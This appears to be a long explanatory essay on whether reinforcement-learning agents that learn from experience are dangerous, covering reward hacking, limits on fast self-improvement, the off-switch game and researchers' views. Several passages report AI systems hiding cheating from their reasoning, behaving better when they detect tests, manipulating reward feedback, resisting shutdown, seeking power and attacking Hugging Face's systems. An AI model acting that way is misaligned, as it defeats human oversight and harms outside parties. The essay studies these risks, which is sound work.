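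OpenAI had relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train these models to reason, but the study didn't isolate its effect, so other parts of the training may have caused the covert actions. Reinforcement learning was also part of the treatment that reduced those actions. The improvement may be overstated, because the treated models more often recognized that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made them behave better. Cohen and colleagues had warned about tests for much the same reason.

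The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 showed that cheating could also have consequences outside a laboratory.

### Agents that learn mainly by reinforcement

Some of this evidence applies to the agents Silver and Sutton want, and some probably doesn't. An agent can exploit a faulty reward without knowing any language, as the boat and the robot hand did. An agent with more possible actions and more time to explore would probably find more faults in its reward. This is the best-supported reason to think that learning from experience adds to the danger.

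If models go from cheating to general malice because they associate cheating with the villains in human stories, an agent that has never read any stories won't do the same. But telling that agent that cheating was acceptable wouldn't help, and it wouldn't have picked up the decent behaviour that also comes from human text. It might treat people the way a chess program treats pawns, sacrificing them without ill will whenever that increased its reward.

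The contrary case is strongest for an agent that starts from nothing, as Silver's superlearner reportedly would. Language models have read about off switches, monitors and how AI companies test their products, which helps them recognize a test. A superlearner would have to discover all this for itself, and until it did, people could watch it make crude attempts to cheat. AlphaZero, one of Silver's greatest successes, is also somewhat reassuring. It became far better than any person at Go without gaming its reward, because it could only place stones and had to win to earn the reward. A developer could likewise keep a superlearner in simulated worlds whose rules it can't break.

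Both reasons for reassurance would weaken as the agent became more useful. Sutton thinks simulated worlds are too small and wants agents to learn in the real world, where the reward comes from sensors and people that an agent can influence. An agent able to run a company would also have to understand people well, including those who could turn it off.

One of Byrnes's readers suggested controlling dangerous AIs by resetting their memories, so that they never learned how to defeat the defences. This suits language models, whose weights stay fixed during use. Resetting a continual learner would erase the experience that made it valuable, unless its owners could identify the dangerous lessons and erase only those.

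Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because he suspects some reward function would produce an AI that was both brilliant and kind. He believes human brains run something like reinforcement learning, with rewards for eating when hungry and penalties for pain, and many very able people still care about others. He thinks kindness in people depends on social instincts that respond to what a person is thinking as well as to what the person does, and nobody yet knows how those instincts work. Until someone does, he sees no plan for a reward that gives strong reason to believe a powerful agent wouldn't kill people if it had the chance.

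## Would the slowness of the real world hold back a runaway AI?

Nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would make a powerful agent kind, so it matters how much time people have to work this out. Near the end of their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton point out that anything that learns from physical experience has to act and then wait for the results. AI might help to design a drug quickly, but testing it on patients would still take a long time. They suggest that such delays "may provide a natural brake on the pace of potential AI self-improvement", which would give people more time.

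The history of Covid vaccines supports those who think the slowness of the real world would hold back a runaway AI. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorize it until that December. Even a perfect designer could have shortened those eleven months by only a few days.

Silver and Sutton say only that the slowness of the real world would hold back progress that relies on physical experience. People who fear a runaway AI mostly imagine one that improves its own software or designs a better successor, and it could test much of that work on computers. How much the real world would slow an AI therefore depends on what kind of experience it needs and how much of it many copies can collect at once.

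### What copies can speed up

Suppose an agent has to run 1,000 independent trials that take a day each. Working alone it needs 1,000 days, while a thousand copies need one day. But if it has to run ten 30-day trials, and can't set up any of them until the previous one ends, it needs 300 days however many copies are running. In general, if R rounds have to follow one another, and each contains N independent trials of d days, then k copies (up to N) need

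R × d × N/k days

Adding copies can shrink N/k to 1, but R × d days always remain.

The number of rounds isn't always fixed, though. Suppose engineers want to find the lowest of 1,024 temperatures at which a new alloy cracks, and each test takes 30 days in a furnace. With one furnace, an agent would test the middle temperature, rule out half the range and repeat, which takes ten rounds, or 300 days. With 31 furnaces, it could split the range into 32 parts at once, then split the right part into 32 again, and finish in 60 days. With 1,023 furnaces, it would need only 30 days, but it would run 1,023 tests instead of ten, so this works only if equipment is cheap. The slowness of the real world holds an agent back most when each trial needs something that the last one produced. For example, a plant breeder who crosses the best plants of each generation has to wait for them to grow.

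An agent may also learn before the final result arrives. Patel asked Sutton how an AI could learn to run a startup, which might pay off once in ten years. Sutton answered that temporal-difference learning already handles this, because each sign of progress reinforces the steps that led to it.

Doctors do something similar when they judge a treatment by a blood test, but early signs can mislead. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. When a large trial counted deaths, patients on two of the drugs had died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. Someone still has to check the early estimates against long-run results, which take years to collect.

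### From seconds to decades

The wait varies enormously between fields. These are rough figures:

| Field | Wait for one result | What limits how many copies can learn at once |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Under a second to minutes | Chips |
| Software | Seconds to hours | Chips |
| AI research | Minutes for a small experiment, months for a large model | Chips |
| Computer break-ins | Seconds to days | Targets, and defenders who notice |
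| Robotics | Seconds to minutes | Robots, and people to repair them |
| Medicine | Days for cells, years for patients | Laboratories and volunteers |
| Laws and institutions | Months to decades | Few countries or companies willing to experiment |

The slowness of the real world hardly held back AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics system, which generated a hundred million proofs of its own. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A language model translated about a million ordinary maths problems into roughly 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them, and a program called Lean checked its proofs. AlphaProof received a reward of −1 for every step, so it learned to prefer short proofs. The main training took about 80,000 chip-days, which is 219 years on one chip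 but 20 days on 4,000.

Mistakes in the training material also do less harm in mathematics. When the language model mistranslated a problem, the result was still a genuine mathematical statement, and AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving it. But a robot trained in a simulation with the wrong friction learns something false about the real world.

An AI can get fast feedback on the software it writes, but only on what a test can check. A program's tests may run in seconds, while it takes weeks to find out whether customers like the program and years to find out whether other engineers can maintain it. An agent with plenty of chips would therefore improve fastest at passing tests.

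Breaking into computers is quick too, since a failed attempt has little consequence unless a defender notices. The agents that attacked Hugging Face built a large operation in under three days. Robots can practise in parallel if someone builds enough of them. Ten thousand robots each trying one grasp a minute would make 14.4 million attempts a day.

Adding volunteers can shorten some of the waiting in a medical trial, but not all of it. Moderna gave about 30,000 people either its vaccine or a placebo, so that enough of them would soon catch the virus to show whether the vaccine worked. With 3,000 volunteers, it would have waited roughly ten times as long for the same number of infections. But more volunteers could not shorten the 28 days between the first and second doses.

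### Can simulation replace the wait?

The slowness of the real world would hold back a runaway AI less if the AI could learn in a good simulator, because computers can run years of simulated experience in a day. Sutton doubts that anyone can build one that is good enough. On the Sequoia Capital podcast he called any simulation of the world "microscopic", and said no program could capture the wear in a robot's motors or what is going on in other people's minds. If he is right, agents will have to learn most of what they need at the pace of the real world, which would slow a runaway AI considerably.

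People who trust simulation can point to a robot hand that OpenAI trained in 2019 to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The hand practised only in simulation, collecting about 13,000 years of experience in several months. The engineers kept changing the size of the cube, the friction and other features, so the hand learned to cope with many slightly inaccurate simulations. The real hand could then solve a cube, though only one time in five for the hardest scrambles. The simulator was inaccurate, as Sutton would expect, but it replaced an enormous amount of real practice.

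Silver and Sutton take a middle position in their paper. They say agents that mastered games in simulators never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world, but they also suggest that an agent looking for stronger materials could get its reward from a materials simulator.

An agent that built its own simulator of the world, as Javed recommends, could try out a thousand plans in it for every one it carried out. Sutton said that, outside fields like Go and maths where people already know the rules, nobody has yet built a system that learns such a model and plans with it. MuZero, a program from Silver's team at DeepMind, is a counterexample, because it learned to predict what mattered in chess, Go and Atari games and planned with those predictions. Javed narrowed the claim to models whose abstractions the agent discovers for itself.

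If Oak Lab succeeds, the agents Sutton hopes to build will learn more from each real trial and need fewer of them. The slowness of the real world would therefore limit them less than it limits today's inefficient learners. It would still limit them to some extent, because a model can't contain facts that nobody has observed. For example, an agent that reasoned from what doctors knew in 1985 would probably have prescribed the heart drugs too.

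### Learning once and copying

Sutton told Patel that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas a digital intelligence could do it once and pass on a copy. He expected this ability to matter much more than learning from people. It also means that the slowness of the real world would delay only the first agent to learn a skill. Each new human surgeon takes a decade or so to train, but an AI that had taken ten years to learn surgery could work in a thousand hospitals the next day, if they had the robots.

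Copies still need chips and electricity. Oak Lab aims to run a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts, which would greatly ease that limit. Sutton thinks 2,000 watts should be possible now, and Javed thinks 20 watts could be possible in five to ten years. Ignoring cooling, a 100-megawatt data centre could run 50,000 such agents at 2,000 watts each, or five million at 20 watts. Even five million agents couldn't shorten a series of ten 30-day trials if each depended on the one before, but they could run huge numbers of independent trials wherever chips were the main limit.

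The copies would also have to combine what they learned. Sutton worries about hidden goals and viruses, and he also wasn't sure that a copy sent off to learn something very new could rejoin the original, because it might have changed too much.

AlphaProof avoided the problem of merging altered minds because its many workers fed their attempts into the training of one network. Sharing records of experience is easier, but the network still has to learn from all those records. Sutton and Javed expect many minds of one design, each with different knowledge. In that case the population could learn far faster than any single mind.

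### Can AI speed up AI research?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study the loop that worries people most, in which more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms, and those algorithms make the next AI more capable. They ask when this loop would make progress keep speeding up even if nobody added researchers or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

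Their rough calculation starts from past data, which suggest that 1 percent more research effort improves algorithmic efficiency by about 1 percent, so developers need about 1 percent less computation to reach the same ability. That gain raises an AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, by about 0.065 points. If each extra point raises research effort by x percent, the original 1 percent increase in effort leads to a further increase of 0.065x percent. Progress accelerates if that further increase is more than 1 percent, so x has to be above about 15.

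Cunningham and colleagues estimate that x has been at most about 9. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between two other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9 percent a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, estimates of the benefit to engineers were not clearly above zero. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

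The productivity gain per point may have risen recently even though it averages 9 percent, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is likely. If the fourfold figure were right and the first eight points had raised productivity by only a tenth in total, the last eight would have raised it by more than 17 percent each, which is above the threshold. Nobody has measured how the gain was split, so the calculation is weak evidence about next year.

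AI research is also slowed by the need to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its products. A thousand AI researchers can think of a thousand times as many ideas as one, but if they share a fixed stock of chips, they can't test them all. Some better algorithms may also help only in larger models, which need more chips.

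Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, overall efficiency would only double, and then progress would stall until AI learned to improve the other.

In the near term, Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration more likely in tasks that computers can check easily, such as software, games and mathematics, than in messier work. But they add that such a system might discover learning algorithms that need very few examples and keep updating the weights during use, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Oak Lab is looking for such algorithms, so research that runs entirely on chips could make the slowness of physical learning less of a limit on AI.

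### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect delays even after AI learns to do something. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products, deciding to use them, and the slower spread of use through society, which may require companies to reorganize and legislators to change laws. They think the spread is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. Prospect reports that they expect AI to take decades, not months, to transform most fields. Systems for predicting sepsis have often failed in real hospitals, and self-driving cars have kept encountering unusual situations.

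Narayanan also argues in a set of slides that adoption limits invention. He writes that learning from the internet is over and that AI now "needs to learn by doing", so it can improve only as people put it to use. His argument is very close to Silver and Sutton's, though he expects AI to remain an ordinary technology and they expect superhuman agents.

His argument works best where an AI needs people's permission to act. A hospital can refuse to buy a system until it has seen years of evidence, and the system learns nothing there in the meantime. An agent that trains on its maker's own computers doesn't have to wait for that approval, and neither does a criminal who uses such an agent.

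### Slow learning and quick harm

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their argument about slow adoption concerns jobs and the economy. To counter misuse, they rely instead on resilience, meaning many defences spread across society. They consider keeping dangerous technology out of the wrong hands a brittle strategy because it depends on a single chokepoint.

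The slowness of real-world experience, which Silver and Sutton see as a brake on AI, limits how fast an agent can learn new things about the world, but not what it can do with what it already knows. An agent that knew enough to deceive its user or break into a bank could do so without further experience. Helpful uses also often need more evidence than harmful ones. A drug company has to show in large trials that its product works and is reasonably safe, whereas a poisoner can use a substance that chemists have understood for a century.

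Slow results also delay the people who are supposed to correct the agent. Silver and Sutton want to adjust an agent's reward when the agent causes concern, but people may not become concerned until the damage shows. If a bank used copies of one agent to approve 10,000 loans a day under a rule that seems sensible but gets borrowers into trouble after two years, it would have made 7.3 million loans by the time the first borrowers complained.

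The slowness of the real world would still help, because if an agent needed years of practice to become dangerous, people would have years to notice its mistakes and strengthen their defences. But defences spread slowly too. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later WannaCry, a malicious program that couldn't learn, used that flaw to spread around the world within a day. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, not all of which had installed the fix.

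## How far do reinforcement-learning researchers disagree about the danger?

Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, the two founders of modern reinforcement learning, won the Turing Award together in March 2025, but they gave reporters very different impressions of how dangerous learning agents will be. Sutton told BetaKit that "the doomers are out of line". Barto thought it wrong to release AI software to millions of people without safeguards, according to TechSpot's *Reinforcement learning pioneers harshly criticize the "unsafe" state of AI development*, which drew on the Financial Times.

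### Barto's complaint about engineering

TechSpot reports that both men compared AI companies to builders who test a bridge by letting the public drive over it. The rest of the criticism came from Barto, who said that good engineers try to reduce the harm a technology can do and that AI companies weren't doing this.

That last claim is too strong, because the large companies were already testing models for dangerous abilities before release. But his complaint applies to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice as much as to an agent that might seize power, because in both cases the mistakes harm strangers. It doesn't depend on superintelligence or on any forecast. The attack on Hugging Face fits his complaint fairly well, because OpenAI was still testing its agents and an outside company suffered the damage.

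In print, Barto and Sutton had been closer. In 2018 they ended the second edition of their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, with a discussion of AI's dangers. They warned that a learning agent may find unexpected ways to earn reward, and recalled stories such as "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which magic does what someone asked for rather than what he wanted. They thought researchers urgently needed to adapt the methods of control engineering, which keeps autopilots and chemical plants stable, so that learning agents could act safely in the physical world. Sutton therefore knows the problem of faulty rewards well. He and Barto differ more over how alarmed people should be and whether anyone should slow AI companies down.

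### Who signed the 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023).

Barto, David Silver, Stuart Russell and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Sutton seems not to have signed at the time. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* mentions both writers of the standard textbook on AI, Russell and Peter Norvig, but only "an author" of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, which Barto and Sutton wrote together.

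Many other reinforcement-learning researchers signed too. The Center for AI Safety lists Philip Thomas and Scott Niekum, both former doctoral students of Barto's, as well as Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State University, Jakob Foerster of Oxford and Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, who led the development of one of the field's most widely used algorithms, signed as a co-founder of OpenAI. Clare Lyle of Google DeepMind, another signatory, studies why neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn, one of the problems Sutton's continual backprop is meant to solve. So some researchers who work on agents that learn from experience don't share Sutton's calm about the danger.

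The signatures are weaker evidence of how worried each person was, because the sentence they signed contains no probability, date or policy. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sign it, since even that risk is worse than most things governments worry about. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed and went on building more powerful systems. A missing signature is even weaker evidence, because nobody has published a list of people who were asked and refused.

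### Silver signed the statement and is building the agent

Silver signed a warning about extinction from AI and wrote with Sutton that learning from experience will increase some risks. He then founded Ineffable Intelligence to build an agent that learns that way. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* presents the move as a bet that language models alone won't reach superintelligence.

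These positions are consistent if he thinks people can correct the agent's goals as they go along, as he and Sutton proposed in 2025. He can then see the danger as something for designers to solve, while Sutton is often more concerned about the fear of AI than about the danger itself. Steven Byrnes criticizes the idea of correcting goals this way, arguing that an agent could manipulate the feedback.

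His company has offered little detail. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner*, an investor's announcement, quotes Silver as wanting the company to represent "the best of humanity, for humanity". This states an aim without explaining how to achieve it, though it suggests that he expects people to be around to benefit. In September 2026 the company confirmed that it had hired six "cofounders" and declined to comment further. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, says their jobs cover reinforcement learning, science, research engineering, computing, fundraising and "mission acceleration". None is a safety job, although a young company could give that work to someone less senior.

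Two of the new hires have worked on systems that took over decisions designers usually make. Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning, was one of the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms, and Kahn thinks his hiring suggests that Ineffable will automate such research. Wojciech Czarnecki, who will oversee science, worked on agents that learned to play capture the flag in teams. Each agent also developed its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag, because the result of a whole match gave it too little to learn from.

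Using an AI to find an agent's learning method or to tune its rewards is useful, but each makes the agent harder to understand. Sutton expects designers to understand their creations because they will understand the learning method, even if they can't read what an agent has learned. If an AI does both jobs, the designers lose much of that understanding.

### Legg's reasons for wanting language models

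Legg is the clearest example of someone who takes the danger seriously and expects language models to get most of the way to AGI. In a December 2025 interview, he gave a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. In July 2026 the Chinese site Huxiu reported his view that the remaining gaps in today's language models will close within one to three years.

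Shane Legg has worried about the dangers of AI for a long time. He told TIME in 2023 that he used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, and that "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". In a 2011 interview on the site LessWrong, he gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century. Asked how likely a disaster would be soon after human-level AI arrived, he said it might be 5 percent or 50 percent and that nobody had a good estimate.

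Legg's ideas about safety depend on what language models learn from people. In an October 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a safe AI needs a good model of the world, a good understanding of human ethics and reliable reasoning. It could then predict the results of each possible action and judge them, while people checked its reasoning. A language model that has read a great deal of moral argument has a head start on the ethics, and it reasons in words that people can read.

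Silver's superlearner would have neither advantage at first, so if Sutton and Silver are right about where AI is going, Legg loses much of what his plan relies on. Even for language models, his plan has a gap, because an AI can understand ethics thoroughly without caring about it. Checking a model's reasoning is also fragile, since OpenAI found that training can teach a model to leave its cheating out of that reasoning.

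### Russell's argument against fixed objectives

Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, has helped shape reinforcement learning, especially by studying how a machine can infer people's goals from their behavior. He thinks AI went wrong at the start, when researchers defined an intelligent machine as one that achieves the objective people give it. He developed the argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and discussed on a World Economic Forum podcast why machines that overtake people would require algorithms to be designed differently.

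People can't write down everything they care about, so any fixed objective leaves something out. In one of Russell's examples, people ask a superintelligent system to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It invents an effective catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, because the objective didn't mention oxygen. A weak machine with this objective would do little harm, but a more capable one finds more extreme solutions, so progress in AI makes the same mistake worse. The machine would also resist being switched off, because it can't fix the oceans if it isn't running.

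Russell proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences, but which starts out unsure what they are and treats people's behaviour as evidence about them. Such a machine has a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked out why. Let U be how much a plan would help the person, with a negative number if it would do harm. The machine doesn't know U and has three options:

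Go ahead: E[U]

Switch itself off: 0

Propose the plan and let the person decide: E[max(U, 0)]

Letting the person decide yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0, because a person who knows their own mind will allow the plan when U is positive and stop it otherwise. On average, this is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever the machine thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

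Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates an 80 percent chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10, and a 20 percent chance that they are family letters, in which case throwing them out is worth −20. Throwing them out without asking is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Asking the owner first is worth 8 on average, because the owner will save the letters. A robot with a fixed objective of clearing the house would gain nothing by asking, because it would be certain that the papers should go.

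This result assumes that the owner never makes a mistake. If the owner answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot does better to act without asking once e is above one third. Now suppose the robot has lived with the family for years and is 99 percent sure that the papers are rubbish. Acting without asking is then worth 9.7, and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. The robot prefers to act without asking if it thinks the owner gets such questions wrong more than about 2 percent of the time, as most people do.

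That is a serious difficulty for agents that learn throughout their lives, because the more they learn about people, the less reason they have to defer to them. This may be fine if the robot really does know better, but if it is confident and wrong, the off switch fails just when people need it. Ryan Carey, another safety researcher, showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that the incentive to accept shutdown can also disappear when designers make mistakes in building the machine's beliefs about people. A defender of Russell could answer that a well-designed machine would never become so sure of what people want, because their preferences change and nobody reveals all of them.

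Russell and Silver agree more than their reputations suggest, since both reject a reward that designers set once and never revise. In Silver's proposal, a person's satisfaction helps determine the reward the agent tries to maximize, so the agent can gain by faking signs of satisfaction. Russell's machine would treat satisfaction as evidence of the person's preferences, which it can't alter. Forcing someone to smile wouldn't make them better off, so a machine that understood this would gain nothing by it. Russell's design is therefore safer in theory, but nobody has built a highly capable agent that works this way, and Silver's is closer to what researchers know how to train.

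Russell and Sutton are much further apart. Russell wants a machine with no aims except to serve people, while Sutton thinks that making intelligent beings serve would turn them into enemies. Russell could reply that his machine wouldn't resent its work, because it would want nothing else. That reply works only if designers can control what an agent comes to want, which is hard to guarantee for one that learns from experience.

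### The view that there is a long way to go

Michael Littman has worked on reinforcement learning since the late 1980s. In an October 2026 interview with Scallan (2026), *From teaching machines to teaching people*, he agreed with Sutton that a system has to face the outcomes of its decisions, and that computers are still far from what animals can do. He said that current methods need examples of almost every possibility before they make reasonable choices, and that no collection of examples could cover all the decisions needed to survive.

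Littman thinks reinforcement learning has worked well in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. But he considers a robot that could find its way around someone's house "very far behind", and said that filling a warehouse with robots to gather experience is too slow. If he is right, an AI that could run the physical economy without people is a long way off. His argument is less reassuring about software, where feedback is quick and easy to get, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to navigate the physical world.

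In a 2015 article for Live Science, Littman called the idea of superintelligent machines enslaving or destroying people science fiction. That was a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so his view may have changed.

Thomas Dietterich, who did early work on breaking reinforcement-learning tasks into smaller ones, was more concerned but also calm. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, published in the October 2015 *Communications of the ACM*, he and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft imagined a passenger telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. A car that took this literally would speed through traffic at 125 miles an hour. They wrote that many stories about runaway superintelligence are versions of this mistake, and that the problem isn't new. They proposed building systems that work out what people mean and ask when unsure. Russell's answer is similar, but he thinks the usual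 way of building AI has to change, whereas Dietterich and Horvitz presented theirs as good design.

Being far from building a general learning agent doesn't settle how much to worry about one, either. Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would say it was too soon to start work. The comparison is fair only if people can already do something useful. Engineers know roughly what an asteroid is like, but nobody yet knows how a general learning agent would work, so some safety research done now may not apply to the agents that are eventually built.

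### One definition of intelligence and opposite conclusions

Marcus Hutter, a theorist who spent years at the Australian National University, supervised Legg's doctorate. In 2007 they proposed a formal definition of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect to collect in that environment, scaled between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

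Legg and Hutter's formula is a mathematical version of the idea Sutton takes from John McCarthy, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. The formula ignores who chose the reward and whether anyone is glad when the agent collects it. An agent that gets its reward by deceiving people scores just as well as one that gets the same reward honestly. Sutton, Legg and Hutter can therefore agree almost completely about what intelligence is and still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

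Hutter had earlier described the ideal agent for such a definition and called it AIXI. It considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Hutter later argued, in a paper with Michael Cohen and Badri Vellambi titled *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, that agents like AIXI would seek unlimited power, including power over people, to secure their reward.

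Hutter responded by looking for better designs. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* lists that paper with another in which Cohen and Hutter describe a pessimistic agent. The agent keeps a set of believable theories about the world and chooses what would work best if the worst of them were true. It can also hand a decision to a human mentor. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that is pessimistic enough will very probably never cause a kind of event that has never happened before. The guarantee also rules out good surprises, which are what Silver most wants from a superlearner.

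Hutter doesn't share Sutton's low opinion of learning from text. Since 2006 he has offered prize money to anyone who can compress a large sample of Wikipedia into fewer bits, on the theory that compressing text well requires understanding it. A program that predicts the next word accurately can compress text well, so he has been rewarding much the same skill that companies train into language models. That doesn't mean he thinks language models alone will become general intelligence.

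Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was writing about agents with learned models of the world in 1990, is closer to Sutton. He told the Guardian in May 2023 that nobody could stop the progress of AI, that most research makes lives longer and easier, and that he worried more about nuclear weapons. In a 2017 Guardian interview he predicted that superintelligent AIs would move into space, where most resources are, and would be about as interested in people as people are in ants. He found this reassuring because people don't try to wipe out ants. But people destroy ant nests when they build roads, and AIs might want to build a lot on Earth before they left.

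### The positions compared

The table lists the most recent statements first. A blank cell means that the person has made no clear public statement on the point, or none that can be dated.

| Researcher | Will language models lead to general AI? | How serious is the danger? | Attitude to succession | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Littman | More examples alone won't be enough | Called machine takeover science fiction in 2015 | | Scallan, October 2026; Live Science, 2015 |
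| David Silver | Not by themselves | Signed the extinction statement; says learning from experience adds some risks | | Kahn, September 2026; The Decoder, 2026; Silver and Sutton, April 2025; Center for AI Safety, May 2023 |
| Richard Sutton | No | Concerns are "overblown" | Inevitable, and people should welcome it | Sequoia Capital, August 2026; Patel, September 2025; BetaKit, March 2025 |
| Shane Legg | Expects the remaining gaps to close in one to three years | Signed the extinction statement; called AI the century's top risk in 2011 | | Huxiu, July 2026; The Decoder, December 2025; Center for AI Safety, May 2023 |
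| Andrew Barto | | Signed the extinction statement; calls current releases unsafe | | TechSpot, March 2025; Center for AI Safety, May 2023 |
| Stuart Russell | Doubts that scaling is enough | Signed the extinction statement; thinks standard AI design is unsafe | Opposed | New Scientist, March 2025; Center for AI Safety, May 2023; *Human Compatible*, 2019 |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | | Less worrying than nuclear weapons | Inevitable, and no cause for fear | Guardian, May 2023 and April 2017 |
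| Marcus Hutter | | Very capable reward-seekers would seek power over people | | Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022 |
| Thomas Dietterich | | Real, but a familiar design problem | | *Communications of the ACM*, October 2015 |

No survey seems to have reported the views of reinforcement-learning researchers separately. General surveys of AI researchers combine their answers with those of everyone else who publishes at the same conferences, so public statements are the only evidence about the group. These statements are a selective sample because journalists seek out prize-winners and people with strong opinions, and thousands of others who publish in the field have never told a reporter what they think about extinction. The statements also span fifteen years in which AI changed enormously, so researchers quoted from 2011 and 2026 were judging different technology.

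### Where the disagreement comes from

Doubts about language models explain very little of the disagreement over AI's dangers. Littman, Silver, Sutton and Russell all doubt that more text and more computing power will be enough. Yet Silver and Russell signed the extinction statement, while Sutton dismisses the fears, as Littman did in 2015. Legg, the one person in the table who expects the gaps in language models to close soon, is among the most worried.

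The different kinds of AI these researchers have in mind explain more of the disagreement. Barto was talking about products that millions of people already use. Littman thinks of a robot that can't yet find its way around a house, and Russell of a machine that pursues its objective extremely well. Sutton pictures many agents of comparable strength, none of which can dominate the rest. Someone who expected one system to pull far ahead would find Sutton's calm hard to understand. Someone who shared Sutton's expectation might find Russell's off switch irrelevant, because people could never get every builder to install one. Careful tests of whether capable learning agents resist correction could narrow this part of the dispute.

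Researchers also interpret the theory differently, especially the role of reward. Sutton uses reward to specify goals, Hutter and Cohen expect a very capable agent to take control of whatever supplies its reward, and Alex Turner doubts that training usually produces an agent that cares about reward at all. The equations can't settle this disagreement because they don't determine what a particular network will learn. Experiments on agents that plan with their own models of the world could help, and the companies that Silver and Sutton have founded may be the first to have such agents to study.

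Sutton and Russell expect similar machines, so they disagree mostly about values. Russell thinks the future should go the way people want, and Sutton thinks people aren't entitled to insist on that. No experiment could settle this. But only three of the nine people in the table have said clearly what they think of succession, so the whole field shouldn't be read as a quarrel between these two positions. Silver is the most important of those who haven't. He is trying to build the kind of agent Sutton describes, but he has never publicly said that he would be glad to see it take over.

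## Have language models turned out to be a dead end?

Sutton and Silver have each founded a company on the premise that language models alone won't become general intelligence. They have set no deadline for this prediction, so no single result can refute it. According to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), Sutton said in Shanghai in July 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years. Two months later OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

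The two sides partly mean different things by AGI. OpenAI means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a model could meet that definition with an enormous stock of ready-made skills. ARC Prize, which publishes tests of AI, cares about learning, as Sutton does. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

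Sutton's reasons are easier to check than his forecast. In his interviews with Patel in 2025 and Sequoia Capital in 2026, he made five claims that evidence could contradict. Put a little more bluntly than he put them, they are:

1. A language model can't work towards an outcome in the world.
2. A language model doesn't change when something unexpected happens.
3. It generalizes badly to situations that its training didn't cover.
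4. It can't reach the expertise of someone with a PhD while its weights stay fixed.
5. Its progress will run into a ceiling, because the supply of human data is finite.

### Working towards an outcome

Sutton is right about a network that only predicts text, since predicting the next word changes nothing in the world. But companies now also use RL to train these networks to finish tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software.

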